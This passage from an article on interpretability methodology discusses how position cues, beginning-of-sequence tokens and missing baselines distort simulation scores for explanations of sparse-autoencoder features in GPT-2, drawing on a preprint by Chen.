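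An earlier version of the random cutting chose each occurrence's position in the window from those possible for that occurrence. An occurrence near the start of a chunk can only appear near the start of a window, and one near the end only near the end, so the peaks clustered at both ends of the windows. Chen noticed this and discarded the windows before scoring anything.

These are the average scores on the final windows:

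| Prediction | Average score, 49 features |
| --- | --- |
| Jev | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanations | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.194 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shuffled explanations | 0.019 |
| Centre token | 0.003 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature separately | 0.171 |
| Each window's true average activation | 0.166 |

The position cue is gone, since no single position works for all features. The 0.171 comes from using the true activations to pick the best of the 64 positions for each feature. With only five active windows per feature, some position will usually match a peak or two by luck. Jev beat this score on 38 of the 49 features and Llama on only 25. Llama's result is therefore less impressive, although it clearly did better with the right explanation than with a shuffled one.

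The windows still mix active and random text, so differences between excerpts remain. Chen left these in and reported the between-excerpt and within-excerpt parts separately. Jev's within-excerpt part, 0.285, is well above the 0.166 that perfect knowledge of the window averages would give.

These windows also reduce the worry that Jev had learned the answers in training, because their activations, unlike OpenAI's, weren't public before the study. The web pages may well have been in Jev's training data, but that matters less because they don't contain the activations.

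#### The token at the start

Anyone who builds such windows has to put a beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of a text, in front of each text before running the subject model. GPT-2 produces unusually large internal values for whatever comes first, and the autoencoder in Chen's study was trained with the marker in that position. Without the marker, the first real word gets those large values instead, and the autoencoder receives numbers unlike any it normally gets for a word.

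Chen measured the effect by recomputing the activations for Neuronpedia's snippets. The new values had a median correlation with the stored ones of 0.978 when the marker was included and 0.082 when it was not. Without the marker, the internal values at the first word were about 29 times their usual size, and a median of 84% of the autoencoder's total activation fell on that word. Excluding that word from the comparison raised the correlation to 0.985, so the rest of the text was nearly unaffected.

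The omission would make a simulation score unreliable. A feature for chess terms would seem to fire on the first word of every excerpt, whatever the word was, and even a perfect explanation of the feature would not predict this. A simulator could then score very well by always predicting that the feature fires on the first word, so a researcher who had just removed one position cue could introduce another.

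### Whether the cue changes the ranking

If a cue changed every feature's score by the same amount, comparisons between features would still be valid. Chen tested this with Jev on the 49 features, and decided in advance that the cue would count as harmful if the features' scores on the stored snippets followed the centre rule's scores more closely than they followed Jev's scores on the random windows.

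The snippet scores instead correlated less with the centre rule's scores (rank correlation 0.512) than with the random-window scores (0.732). The 95% interval for the difference ran from -0.52 to 0.06. Chen concludes that the snippet scores are related to the position of the peak, but that the test didn't show any harm to the ranking. The relation may not come from the cue, because a feature that fires on exactly one word suits the centre rule and is probably also easier to explain.

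This is weak evidence that the ranking is safe. Chen ran the same decision rule on artificial scores that mixed the centre rule's results with the random-window scores. The test first detected harm when the centre rule had a weight of 0.6, so the cue could contribute half of the mixture undetected. Given the split-half reliabilities of the two sets, noise alone would lower a perfect correlation to about 0.9, but the observed correlation was 0.732. Some features may therefore really have changed places, though the two sets also differ in length, source and share of inactive text.

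The level of the scores changed more clearly. Jev's average fell from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on the random windows, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The sets also differed in other ways, so the drop can't be attributed to the cue alone. A researcher who compared one autoencoder's snippet scores with another's scores on ordinary text could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between the autoencoders.

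The ranking test comes from a single-author preprint and used one scorer, 49 features and one autoencoder. Chen didn't run any current closed language model as a simulator, and a stronger simulator might be better at either ignoring the cue or finding it. Chen plans to release the code and the advance plans only on publication, so readers can't yet check that the plans came before the tests.

There seems to be no published reply or replication yet. The part about OpenAI's data would be easy to repeat. The release includes the simulation results for each explanation, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software, so anyone could compute the split and the order rule for all 307,200 neurons without calling a simulator. Researchers who recompute the activations would probably get slightly different values, because OpenAI reported in August 2023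 that it had run GPT-2 with a slightly different activation function from the original model's.

### Controls to report with a score

The shuffled-explanation control tests whether the simulator uses the explanation at all. It needs a full second run of the simulator, though a sample of units is usually enough to estimate an average. It doesn't show whether a much simpler method would have scored higher.

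The best score a rule can get on the same items without the explanation is a more meaningful baseline than random guessing, which researchers often use. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting sparse-autoencoder features that marks 0.5 as the random baseline for yes-or-no scores. One of those scores comes from asking a model whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation. In Neuronpedia's stored runs of a similar test, the texts where the feature was inactive had more marks, so simply counting the marks scored 0.969, while the language models that had the explanation scored 0.838. *DECODE*'s test items may not have this flaw, but 0.5 is the right baseline only if there is no such shortcut.

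Researchers should choose the rules before looking at the results, because the best of many rules will look good by chance. Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every rule tested and loses that advantage when the explanations are shuffled. That seems too strict for OpenAI's excerpts. Jev's 0.197 is below the order rule's 0.227, but Jev had no access to the order, and its score collapsed when the explanations were shuffled, which shows that it was using the correct ones. When a score fails to beat a rule, researchers have reason to distrust its size and build better test items, but they can't conclude that the explanation was useless.

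The within-excerpt part requires no extra simulation, because it is computed from the same predictions as the score. Studies should report both $r_w$ and the within part's contribution to the total, since a simulator that exaggerates the differences between excerpts lowers the contribution even if it finds tokens just as well. If a new explainer raises the total but not $r_w$, its explanations probably describe the right topics but are no better at identifying the tokens on which the units fire.
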